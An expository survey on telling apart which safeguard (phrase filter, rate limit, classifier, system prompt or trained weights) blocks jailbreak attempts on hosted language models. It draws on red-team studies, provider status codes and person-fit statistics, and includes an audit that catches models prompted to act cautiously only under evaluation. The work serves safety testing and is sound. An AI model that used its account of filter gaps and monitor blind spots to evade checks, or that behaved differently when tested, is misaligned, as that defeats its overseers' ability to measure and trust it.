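Someone who can't read the logs but can change the configuration can remove a layer and see what changes. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) does this with four small programs that imitate chatbots. The first has no defenses. The second has a filter for eight known jailbreak phrasings. The third has only budget controls, which cap the length of answers, allow a single model and limit each user to five requests per second. The fourth has the filter, the budget controls, a login for the chatbot's tools and a component that removes passwords and personal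 data. The table shows how many signs of vulnerability 17 test attacks produced in each program.

| Threat | No defenses | Phrase filter | Budget controls | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leak of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leak of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
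| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The third column is misleading because it shows jailbreaks and leaks disappearing under budget controls, which cannot recognize either. The test sent all its attacks quickly from one address, so the rate limit rejected many before they could work. When Maiorano slowed the requests down and used a larger set of 60 attacks, the budget controls blocked none. A tester should therefore record a rate-limit response as a transport error, so that it isn't counted as a blocked jailbreak.

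The imitation chatbots have no refusal training, so Maiorano also put a real model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the phrase filter. Together they blocked 6 of 60 original attacks and 5 of 300 paraphrases, the same as the filter alone. Maiorano concluded that the model's training added nothing measurable on these attacks. But the test counted a response as blocked only if it contained the filter's fixed wording or arrived with certain error codes, so a refusal in Gemini's own words would usually have been counted as a successful attack.

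A follow-up, *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (Maiorano, 2026), switched the filter off and again found no refusals by matching phrases. However, a language-model judge found that Gemini refused 56 to 100 percent of attacks that a language model had reworded, depending on the type of threat. These figures don't measure how much the model contributed, because the judge assessed a different and much smaller set of attacks, and the same Gemini model wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers. Still, they make it likely that phrase matching had missed real refusals, and removing a filter reveals little if the grader can't recognize what the remaining safeguard does.

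Removing one layer at a time also misses interactions between layers, as Maiorano acknowledges. Testing every combination of k layers takes 2^k configurations, or 128 for a stack of seven. Good records can reduce the number of runs needed. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a control room, has ten guardrail layers that a tester can switch on and off, although some depend on others. Each layer logs whether it allowed, modified or blocked something, and why. Logging modifications is useful because a layer that rewrites a request can cause a later refusal without blocking anything itself.

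### Changing the model or its instructions

A tester can also keep the filter and replace the model. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the same guardrail raised the safety scores of six AI agents by between 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 7.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2), so its benefit depended partly on the model. Extra safety instructions in the system prompt had less consistent effects, raising DeepSeek's score by 5.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.4 but lowering GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.3.

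To learn about a filter itself, a tester should compare its decisions with those of other filters on identical inputs, rather than their effects on the final score. This is easy for filters that read only the request. Filters that read answers or proposed actions receive different inputs from each model, so the tester has to record one model's outputs and run every filter on them.

An outsider can usually add safeguards to a hosted model but not remove the provider's own. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure an added defense on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the provider's filter already kept the success rate of text attacks near zero, leaving almost no room for the added defense to lower it.

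The system prompt is the easiest layer for most testers to change. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, with 100 system prompts. The attack success rate ranged from 22 to 80 percent depending on the prompt. A difference that large between two products therefore doesn't prove that their weights differ or that one of them has a filter.

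Even a single example can make a model look more cautious. Helm and colleagues placed one harmful request and a refusal ahead of each prompt, choosing the example that worked best for each model. This reduced successful attacks, but the models also answered fewer harmless requests, down from 73 to 41 percent. Before comparing weights or filters, a tester should give every deployment the same system prompt, or none.

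### The same weights on another host

If the model's weights are open, the tester can run it without a filter, which is the most direct test. In the worked example of the swap, attack A on subject Y would succeed against the unfiltered model 80 percent of the time in the original arrangement and 10 percent in the swapped one. If the tester makes ten attempts and concludes "original" when at least five succeed and "swapped" otherwise, the chance of error is below 1 percent in either case.

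The best-known real case involves political censorship rather than dangerous requests, but it raises the same question of which component is responsible. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the official app for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, has server-side filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Someone who tested only the app might have attributed all of the censorship to those filters.

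Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that R1's censorship persists when people run the weights privately. They collected about 10,030 prompts that R1 censored, excluding any that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe. They needed this filter because many prompts in an existing set about China were harmful in themselves, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of that set.

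About 97 percent of R1's responses were stock statements in favor of the Chinese government's position, and fewer than 3 percent were explicit refusals. Both kinds lacked the written reasoning that R1 normally produces before an answer. Testers should look beyond refusals, because a search for apologies would have missed nearly all of the censorship in the weights.

This comparison is impossible for closed models, and online access alone often leaves it uncertain which component refused. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, returned error code 400 on sensitive prompts about Taiwan. The paper takes this as a sign of a filter that intercepts the request before it reaches the model, but acknowledges that a study using only online services may not fully distinguish such filters from censorship in the weights.

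Companies that serve the same open-weight model can differ in more than their filters. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists safety wrappers, context windows and quantization among the differences. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, may itself change some refusals. A tester should therefore run the weights privately at the host's precision, with the same system prompt and sampling settings, and include harmless requests. If the host refuses many requests that the private copy answers, and the private copy refuses hardly any that the host answers, a filter is the most likely cause.

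Comparing a company's website with its programming interface is less reliable, since both may use the same filter. For DeepSeek, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found in informal trials that the programming interface reproduced what website users saw. OpenAI's chat website appears to check both the prompt and the answer with a moderation tool that the company also offers separately, so a tester can send the same texts to that tool and see whether its flags coincide with the refusals. A match would only suggest that the tool caused the refusals, because the public tool has more than one version and the website may use different thresholds.

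### What the providers' codes reveal

A customer who can only send requests still receives status codes along with the text, and some of these codes identify the component that acted. Anthropic documents its codes in some detail.

| What the customer receives | What produced it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Status "refusal" with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" | A classifier | Whether the model would have refused too |
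| Status "refusal" without a category | Probably a classifier, but Anthropic's documents conflict | Which policy applied |
| Error 400 | A check on the input, including one for copyright | Whether the problem was safety or format |
| Ordinary text that declines | The model | Whether training or the system prompt caused it |
| A marker showing a switch to another model | A classifier | What the first model would have answered |

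Two documents conflict on the status given to the model's own refusals. The June 2026 guide by Bricken and colleagues describes them as having the status "refusal", like classifier blocks. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, which covers later models, reserves that status for classifiers and lists the model's refusals as ordinary text. The system may have changed, or one document may be wrong. It is safest to count a refusal with a category as a filter block, count a refusal in ordinary text as the model's, and report the rest as unknown.

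Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that only a classifier's decision triggers the switch to another model, not a rate limit or server error. If a customer has enabled switching, the marker for a switch is therefore evidence of a filter, even when the category is empty.

The timing of a block gives a clue about what the filter reads. If the block arrives partway through an answer, some component was still checking after the model began to write, so an input filter alone cannot explain it. A block before any output is less informative because several kinds of filter could produce it.

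The same features can distort a tester's data. After a switch, later requests in that conversation can go straight to the substitute model for about an hour, with no marker in the text. A tester who ignores the usage record, which lists the models that ran, could attribute the substitute's behavior to the model they requested. Anthropic also tells customers to reset the conversation after a classifier block, since continuing it leads to more refusals. A tester who keeps retrying in the same conversation would count a single block several times.

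The categories also change. In June, Bricken and colleagues listed three: cyber, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic later added one for help with competing AI models and one for general harms. The category for competing models enforces Anthropic's commercial terms, so its blocks don't count as protection against harmful answers.

Other providers divide the outcomes differently. In 2025, Google's Gemini interface reported blocked prompts and blocked answers in separate fields. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service returned an error for a filtered prompt and a special finish code for a filtered answer. OpenAI's interface had a finish code for filtered content and a separate field for some of the model's refusals. The Google and Microsoft codes therefore showed whether the filter had blocked the prompt or the answer, and OpenAI's helped to distinguish filtering from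 refusals by the model. None of the codes showed what the other safeguards would have done. The codes may have changed since then, so it is safer to check the current documentation before relying on them.

Some codes reveal very little. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, the Chinese company Z.ai rejected every prompt that contained 1,024 encyclopedia entries as "potentially unsafe or sensitive content", without indicating which entry was responsible. The researchers had a similar problem with Moonshot's filter and needed 105 further requests to trace one block to individual passages. Because that filter was inconsistent, they treated a single block as conclusive but required three passes in a row.

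The distinction can also be lost after the provider returns its response. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, keeps separate codes for filtered content, guardrail interventions and classifier refusals. Helm and colleagues instead counted provider blocks and empty responses as refusals when they compared 79 models, so nobody could use the combined count to locate the safeguards.

When the codes don't show which component refused, it can still be possible to tell from outside the system. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) distinguished filter blocks from model refusals this way with an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 98 percent.

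### Disclosure by the developer

The developer can also describe the safeguards in a system card or on a help page. These descriptions rarely give thresholds or error rates, but a tester can use them to make predictions and check them. For example, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes filters that monitor inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If those are the model's only filters, classifier blocks should be common on requests about these weapons and rare on requests about harassment or fraud, which the model should refuse in ordinary text. Frequent classifier blocks on fraud would suggest a filter that the page does not mention.

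A filter may allow some requests on a subject that it has been disclosed to cover. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, because defenders need some of the same help as attackers. A tester whose cybercrime requests mostly fell into the more benign categories might see few blocks and wrongly conclude that no cyber filter existed.

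Billing rules are also evidence of how often a filter blocks harmless requests. Anthropic charges for early blocks in biology, competing AI models and reasoning extraction because it measures few false positives there, but it doesn't charge for them in the cyber or general-harm categories. This suggests harmless requests set off those two filters more often, so a tester should include plenty of harmless cyber requests as controls.

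Outsiders usually cannot verify such statements in full, though the embedded outside assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late 2026 may be able to check more. Separate counts of filter blocks and model refusals, together with a test of the model with its filters off, would settle most questions about where the safeguards sit. An assessor with enough access could ask for both and publish the results by harm category without revealing thresholds or individual prompts. The terms of access will determine whether an assessor can get these results. If the developer is allowed to redact the report, it could remove the figures that an outside analyst needs.

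## Judging the profile of a single system

Logs, status codes and open weights can show which component refused, but many evaluators have only one system's responses to a set of test items and perhaps a published pool of other systems' responses to the same items. If they have such a pool, they can get each item's difficulty and discrimination from it. They then only have to estimate the new system's θ and check whether its responses look like those of an ordinary system with that θ.

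### Person fit

Psychometricians call this check person fit. They use it to find test-takers who cheat or answer carelessly, for example those who fail easy questions but pass hard ones. A common statistic is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced in 1985.

Let x be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and let P be the probability of a safe response at the system's estimated θ. The log-likelihood of the whole pattern is

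l₀ = Σ [x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)].

An improbable pattern makes l₀ very negative, but so does a long test. The statistic therefore subtracts the value expected at that θ and divides by the standard deviation:

l_z = (l₀ − E) / √V,

where E = Σ [P log P + (1 − P) log(1 − P)] and V = Σ P(1 − P)[log(P / (1 − P))]².

Here is an illustrative test with six items of equal discrimination.

| Item | P(safe) | System 1 | System 2 |
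|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | safe | unsafe |
| 2 | 0.8 | safe | safe |
| 3 | 0.6 | safe | safe |
| 4 | 0.4 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 5 | 0.2 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 6 | 0.1 | unsafe | safe |
| l₀ | | −1.68 | −6.07 |
| l_z | | +1.05 | −2.46 |

Both systems responded safely to three items, so they have the same estimated θ, the same E (−3.00) and the same √V (1.25). System 2 has a much lower l_z because it failed the easiest item and passed the hardest, and each of those responses had a probability of only 0.1. If item 6 were a biology request in a strong attack form and item 1 a plain cybercrime request, a filter that covers only biology could explain the pattern.

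With many items and a known θ, l_z roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so about 10 percent of ordinary systems would fall below −1.28. In practice the evaluator estimates θ from the same responses, which tends to pull l_z toward zero, so taking the cutoff from the reference pool is safer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with 171 models, and the lowest tenth had an l_z of −0.87 or less.

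### An audit with cautious system prompts

The researchers whose eight benchmarks yielded two or three factors then tested whether l_z could detect a model that changes its behavior during a safety test. They used 196 plain harmful requests from HarmBench. A system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This instruction had three versions, each worded three ways. One applied to every request, one only to the harm category where the model was weakest, and one only to requests containing a trigger phrase. The table shows how many runs had an l_z at or below the cutoff.

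| Where the model was told to be cautious | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One harm category | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Every request | 11 of 31 | 35% |

The counts are small, so the first figure is compatible with a true rate from about 75 to 97 percent. The results also depended on the prompt's wording. The test flagged 7 of 10 runs when the prompt gave the model an incentive to be cautious everywhere, but only 4 of 21 with the other two wordings.

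Uniform caution is hard to detect because it makes the model look like an ordinary model with a higher θ. Selective caution raises the safe rate on only some items, so no single θ fits the pattern well.

A flag can still be wrong more often than right. The cutoff flags 10 percent of ordinary systems by design. Suppose that 5 of every 100 systems behave selectively and the test catches 90 percent of them. It would then flag 4.5 selective systems and 9.5 ordinary ones, so only about a third of the flags would be correct. An evaluator should treat a flag as a reason to collect more data.

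### Ability shifts and response fingerprints

An evaluator who has tested the system before can look for a change in θ instead. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's θ from 40 items and compared it with an earlier estimate. The comparison caught 84 percent of the uniformly cautious runs. Together with l_z, it caught 94 to 97 percent of the runs in each of the three groups, though using both tests also raises the chance of flagging an ordinary model.

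The tests complement each other because uniform caution moved θ by a median of 1.69 logits, while the selective instructions moved it by 0.24 to 0.35. With 40 items of discrimination 1, each with a 50% chance of a safe response, the standard error of θ is 1 / √(40 × 0.25), or 0.32. The difference between two estimates then has a standard error of 0.45, so 40 items are enough to detect a shift of 1.69 but not one of 0.3.

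Response fingerprints need more stored data, namely the system's earlier response to each item. The evaluator repeats the items and counts how many responses changed. This can separate models with the same θ. A 40-item test of θ failed to separate 41 of 8,911 pairs of models, but the two models in each of those pairs responded differently to a median of 1,052 items. In a trial with 16 hosted models and 500 items each, fingerprints correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The remaining two catalog entries gave responses that matched each other at least as closely as each entry's responses matched its own when repeated, and were probably the same model under two names.

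The evaluator also has to know how much a system's responses vary when nothing has changed. Hosted models' responses typically differed from their earlier ones on 2.8 percent of items under one grader and 25 percent under a more sensitive one. Under the more sensitive grader, one model's responses differed on 33.6 percent of items after two months. The researchers conclude that the model had changed, because they expected only 2.0 percent from resampling. The typical rate of 25 percent makes that conclusion look weaker, unless the model was unusually consistent.

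A fingerprint can detect a change in the filter or the weights, but it can't show which of them changed. A dated announcement, such as Anthropic's on August 7, 2026 about Fable 5's biology classifier, can help tell them apart. If an evaluator had sent the same biology and history questions before and after that date, and only the biology responses had changed, the filter would be the likely cause.

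### What a misfit says about location

In the audit, the researchers changed only the system prompt, so the selective patterns appeared with no change to the weights and no new filter. Uneven refusal training, missing knowledge of one subject or a filter on that subject could each produce a similar pattern. A low l_z is evidence that a system behaves selectively, but it does not identify the component responsible.

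The statistic doesn't identify the subject either, but the evaluator can find it by comparing the expected and observed numbers of safe responses in each harm category. Suppose a system's θ implies a 60 percent chance of a safe response to each of 20 biology items. The evaluator expects 12 safe responses, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 2.2. If 19 responses are safe, the excess is 3.2 standard deviations. An evaluator who searched every category for the largest excess should confirm it with new items, because the largest of several chance differences can look like a real effect.

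Person fit is also uninformative unless the system fails some items. A system that responds safely to every item cannot fail an easy item while passing a hard one, so its l_z will usually look normal however its safeguards are arranged. The strongest commercial models respond safely to nearly all plain harmful requests. Stronger attacks would produce failures, but the reference pool must then have been tested with the same attacks and the same grader. Person fit would also miss a filter that most systems in the pool share, as counting dimensions does.

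### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Franco's (2026) red-team study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, shows how these limits matter in practice. Franco tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, starting with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and adding Fable 5.1 some months later. Two attack families covered every request on all three systems. In one, an attacker model rewrote the request in response to the target's replies, which tests all the system's safeguards together. The other used a single persuasive rewording without feedback, which mainly tests trained refusal.

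Five language models from different companies graded the apparent successes, and Franco counted a breach only if at least four of them agreed. This table gives the combined breach rates for both attack families, calculated from Franco's counts. Each system faced 15,652 attempts.

| Harm category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
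| Physical safety | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Criminal and economic | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Content and culture | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Decisions and advice | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| All | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

The counts show that Fable 5 had the lowest rate in eight of the ten categories, not nine as Franco writes. Opus 4.8 also did slightly better on information and politics, with 37 breaches to Fable 5's 41.

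The cybersecurity row is an anomaly. Attacks succeeded 9.24 percent of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.28 percent on Fable 5 and 1.17 percent on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three in seven other categories, so its low cybersecurity rate doesn't just reflect greater caution overall.

If a single disposition determined how a system responded in every domain, its odds of a breach relative to Opus 4.8 would be the same in cybersecurity as elsewhere. Outside cybersecurity, the odds of a breach on Fable 5 were 0.54 times those on Opus 4.8, which predicts about 75 breaches in 1,450 cybersecurity attempts, but Fable 5 had 4. For Fable 5.1, the odds outside cybersecurity were 1.7 times those on Opus 4.8, which predicts about 215 cybersecurity breaches, but it had 17. Sampling error cannot explain gaps this large, so some component of the Fable deployments must treat cybersecurity differently.

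The details are consistent with a filter. Cybersecurity breaches on Fable 5 were rare under all four attack families Franco used on it, including two that were not used on Fable 5.1. The two subcategories where Opus 4.8 did worst, exploit development and phishing or ransomware, accounted for three breaches on Fable 5 and none on Fable 5.1. All 17 of Fable 5.1's breaches were in other parts of the category, such as data poisoning. A filter aimed at hacking might not cover those parts, but training aimed at hacking could leave the same gap.

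### Routing and empty replies

In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic disclosed the cybersecurity filter and the routing of flagged requests to Opus 4.8. This setup could explain why the cybersecurity rate is low, but not its observed value. If Opus 4.8 had answered the flagged requests, attacks on Fable 5 should have succeeded about as often as attacks on Opus 4.8, roughly 9 percent of the time.

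In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reasons the same way about the model's ability. The classifiers fired consistently on the cybersecurity tests, so Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on those tasks when the fallback is on.

The likely explanation is that the fallback, which a programmer has to request, was off in Franco's study. Testers who use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, also have to turn on fallback models themselves. Without fallback, Anthropic returns an empty reply when a classifier blocks a request before any output. An empty reply can't count as harmful, so a filter without fallback would push the breach rate toward zero.

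Franco found that Opus 4.8 gave no reply to 9.0 percent of the attempts, Fable 5.1 to 23.6 percent and Fable 5 to 43.9 percent. Franco treats these empty replies as the model declining to engage, but a classifier block on Anthropic's interface also looks like an empty reply.

Cybersecurity blocks can account for only some of the empty replies. Fable 5 left about 6,870 attempts unanswered, and only 1,450 attempts were about cybersecurity. Even if the filter had blocked all of those, about 5,420 empty replies would remain, or 38 percent of the attempts on other subjects. For Fable 5.1, the figure is at least 16 percent.

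Something other than the cybersecurity filter must have produced those replies. The "general harms" classifier that Anthropic added after June could account for some of the ones on Fable 5.1. Anthropic's June documentation already allowed for refusals without a named category. Technical errors are also possible, because the requests went through a gateway that converts them to another company's format. An evaluator who had saved the status codes could probably settle this quickly.

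### Training, grading and the attacker

The most serious alternative to the filter explanation is better training. Anthropic could have trained the Fable models to refuse cybersecurity requests more firmly than Opus 4.8 does, and we couldn't tell that apart from a filter by breach rates alone.

If the weights of Fable 5 were exactly as vulnerable on cybersecurity as Opus 4.8, and failed independently of the filter, the filter would have had to block about 97 percent of attempts (1 − 4/134). For Fable 5.1, the figure is 87 percent. Such rates are plausible, since Anthropic reports that the classifiers around Fable 5.1 flagged essentially all the harmful examples in its own coverage test. If the filter stopped the attacks, nearly all cybersecurity attempts on Fable 5 should have drawn empty replies, whereas if training stopped them, many should have drawn a refusal in ordinary text. Franco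 gives the share of empty replies only for each system as a whole, which is not enough to check this.

Anthropic's other evidence makes training less likely to be the main cause. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and refused malicious coding tasks about as often. Neither result suggests that the weights are exceptionally resistant on cybersecurity. However, these tests differed from Franco's, and a model can handle plain harmful requests poorly but still resist jailbreaks well.

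Repeating Franco's cybersecurity attacks on Mythos 5 would settle whether Fable's protection comes mainly from its classifiers or its weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* confirms that Mythos 5 does not include those classifiers. If the attacks succeeded on Mythos 5 about 9 percent of the time, the classifiers would explain nearly all of the difference between Fable and Opus 4.8. If they succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, most of the protection would be in the weights.

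Some outsiders could approximate this comparison. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals access to models with reduced blocking, including Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, so they would presumably need the company's agreement to run a jailbreak test.

Opus 4.8 is also an imperfect baseline because it has its own cybersecurity filter. Anthropic tested it with and without safeguards and found it somewhat more capable without them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, its predecessor, Opus 4.7, already blocked high-risk cybersecurity requests automatically, and Anthropic had experimented with reducing that model's cyber abilities during training. Comparing Opus 4.8 with the Fable models therefore probably means comparing a looser filter with a stricter one,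 and the models' training may differ too.

Grading errors probably don't explain the cybersecurity gap. The same five graders judged all three systems, and an error that made cybersecurity answers look harmless should have lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 too. Grading matters more for the overall ranking. One grader confirmed 20 percent of the apparent successes, while another confirmed 66.5 percent. Fable 5.1 looks worse than Opus 4.8 if at least three graders must agree, but slightly better if one or two are enough.

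The attacker had the same search settings for all three systems, but Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker would raise breach rates, so it can't explain Fable 5.1's low rate in cybersecurity. It could explain some of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in other categories. Franco argues that this effect is limited, partly because a stronger attacker should have raised success rates fairly evenly, and the increases were very uneven. Nobody has rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker, which would show how much of the increase came from the attacker.

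### A weaker model or a looser filter

The increase in other categories again raises the question of where the safeguards sit. Persuasion succeeded on 0.42 percent of requests to Fable 5 and 7.63 percent of requests to Fable 5.1. The gap remains when empty replies are excluded, at 0.7 and 9.5 percent, so Franco attributes it to the model's own resistance to persuasion. For the rewriting attack, excluding empty replies brings the two systems closer together, at 9.7 and 12.1 percent.

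But the two systems did not answer the same attempts. If a filter stopped the most dangerous requests to Fable 5, the rest were easier to handle safely. Under persuasion, about 3,000 attempts on Fable 5 got no reply. Without the block, 19 percent of these would have had to succeed for Fable 5 to have as many breaches as Fable 5.1. That is a high rate for persuasion, so a weaker model in Fable 5.1 is still the better explanation for much of the gap. Comparing only the requests that both systems answered would be fairer, though the two attackers worded them differently.

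The cybersecurity row provides a small check on the idea of a separate filter. If Fable 5.1 had a weaker model behind the same filter, then by the product rule its cybersecurity breaches should have risen by the same factor as the others. The rate outside cybersecurity tripled, from 3.0 to 8.9 percent, while cybersecurity breaches rose from 4 to 17. With so few breaches, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 13, which is compatible with a threefold rise. This is weak support, because the factor varied from about 1 for child safety to 10 for intellectual property, and Anthropic had also revised the filter in between.

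According to the disclosure, Fable 5 was also supposed to block or redirect most requests about biology and chemistry at launch. Franco's ten categories include neither subject, so checking this would require a broader test set. A similar drop in a biology category would considerably strengthen the case for filters, especially if harmless biology questions were blocked as well.

A cybersecurity filter is very probably the main reason for the low breach rates on the Fable models. Most of that confidence comes from Anthropic's disclosure. Without it, the breach rates would justify only the conclusion that the Fable deployments have some safeguard specific to cybersecurity that is weaker or missing in Opus 4.8.

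### Why three systems are too few for a latent-trait model

Franco's data contain thousands of items but only three systems, too few to fit the models described earlier. Each item is a request in a given attack form and has one outcome per system, so only eight patterns are possible. In two of them, all three systems respond alike, so the item does not distinguish them. In four, the system with the highest or lowest θ differs from the other two, so the item separates the systems perfectly and its discrimination has no finite estimate. In the last two, the system with the middle θ differs from the others, which no curve that only rises or only falls with θ can reproduce.

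Counting dimensions would be meaningless too, because with only three systems the analyst would find at most two traits, whatever safeguards the systems have. After the analyst subtracts each item's average, the responses of three systems always fit exactly into two dimensions. Two of the three systems are also close relatives.

An evaluator could instead use item properties from a larger pool. They could estimate θ and l_z for Fable 5 with the HarmBench items that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated, if the settings and grader were the same. The evaluator could run the analysis twice, once counting blocks as safe and once leaving them out, to see how much the filter affects the result. The second run would use an unrepresentative set of items, because the filter does not block at random.

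### Claims and the evidence they need

Several of the claims below are common in reports on a single system. The right-hand column gives the least evidence that would justify each one.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The system is unusually safe on this subject | More safe responses than its θ predicts, compared with a pool that faced the same items, attacks and grader, and confirmed on new items |
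| A filter covers this category | Status codes or logs that attribute blocks to a filter for that category, or the same weights tested with and without the filter |
| No filter covers this category | The operator's configuration or logs, since successful attacks only show that a filter missed them |
| The safeguards are in the weights | The same weights refusing the same attacks with every filter and safety instruction removed |
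| The model lacks the dangerous knowledge | Poor results on a knowledge test, using a version of the model that does not refuse, with normal results on other subjects |
| The filter cannot read this kind of input | Equal block rates for harmful and harmless requests in that form, from a filter that separates the same requests in plain text |
| A weaker model answered the flagged requests | The record of which model produced each reply |
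| The safeguards fail independently | Each safeguard's decision on identical inputs, including those that another safeguard blocked, with the difficulty of requests taken into account |
| The system has changed since the last test | Stored responses to the same items, and repeated runs that measure ordinary variation |
| The new version's weights are less safe than the old version's | Both versions tested without filters, with the same requests, attacker, system prompt and graders |
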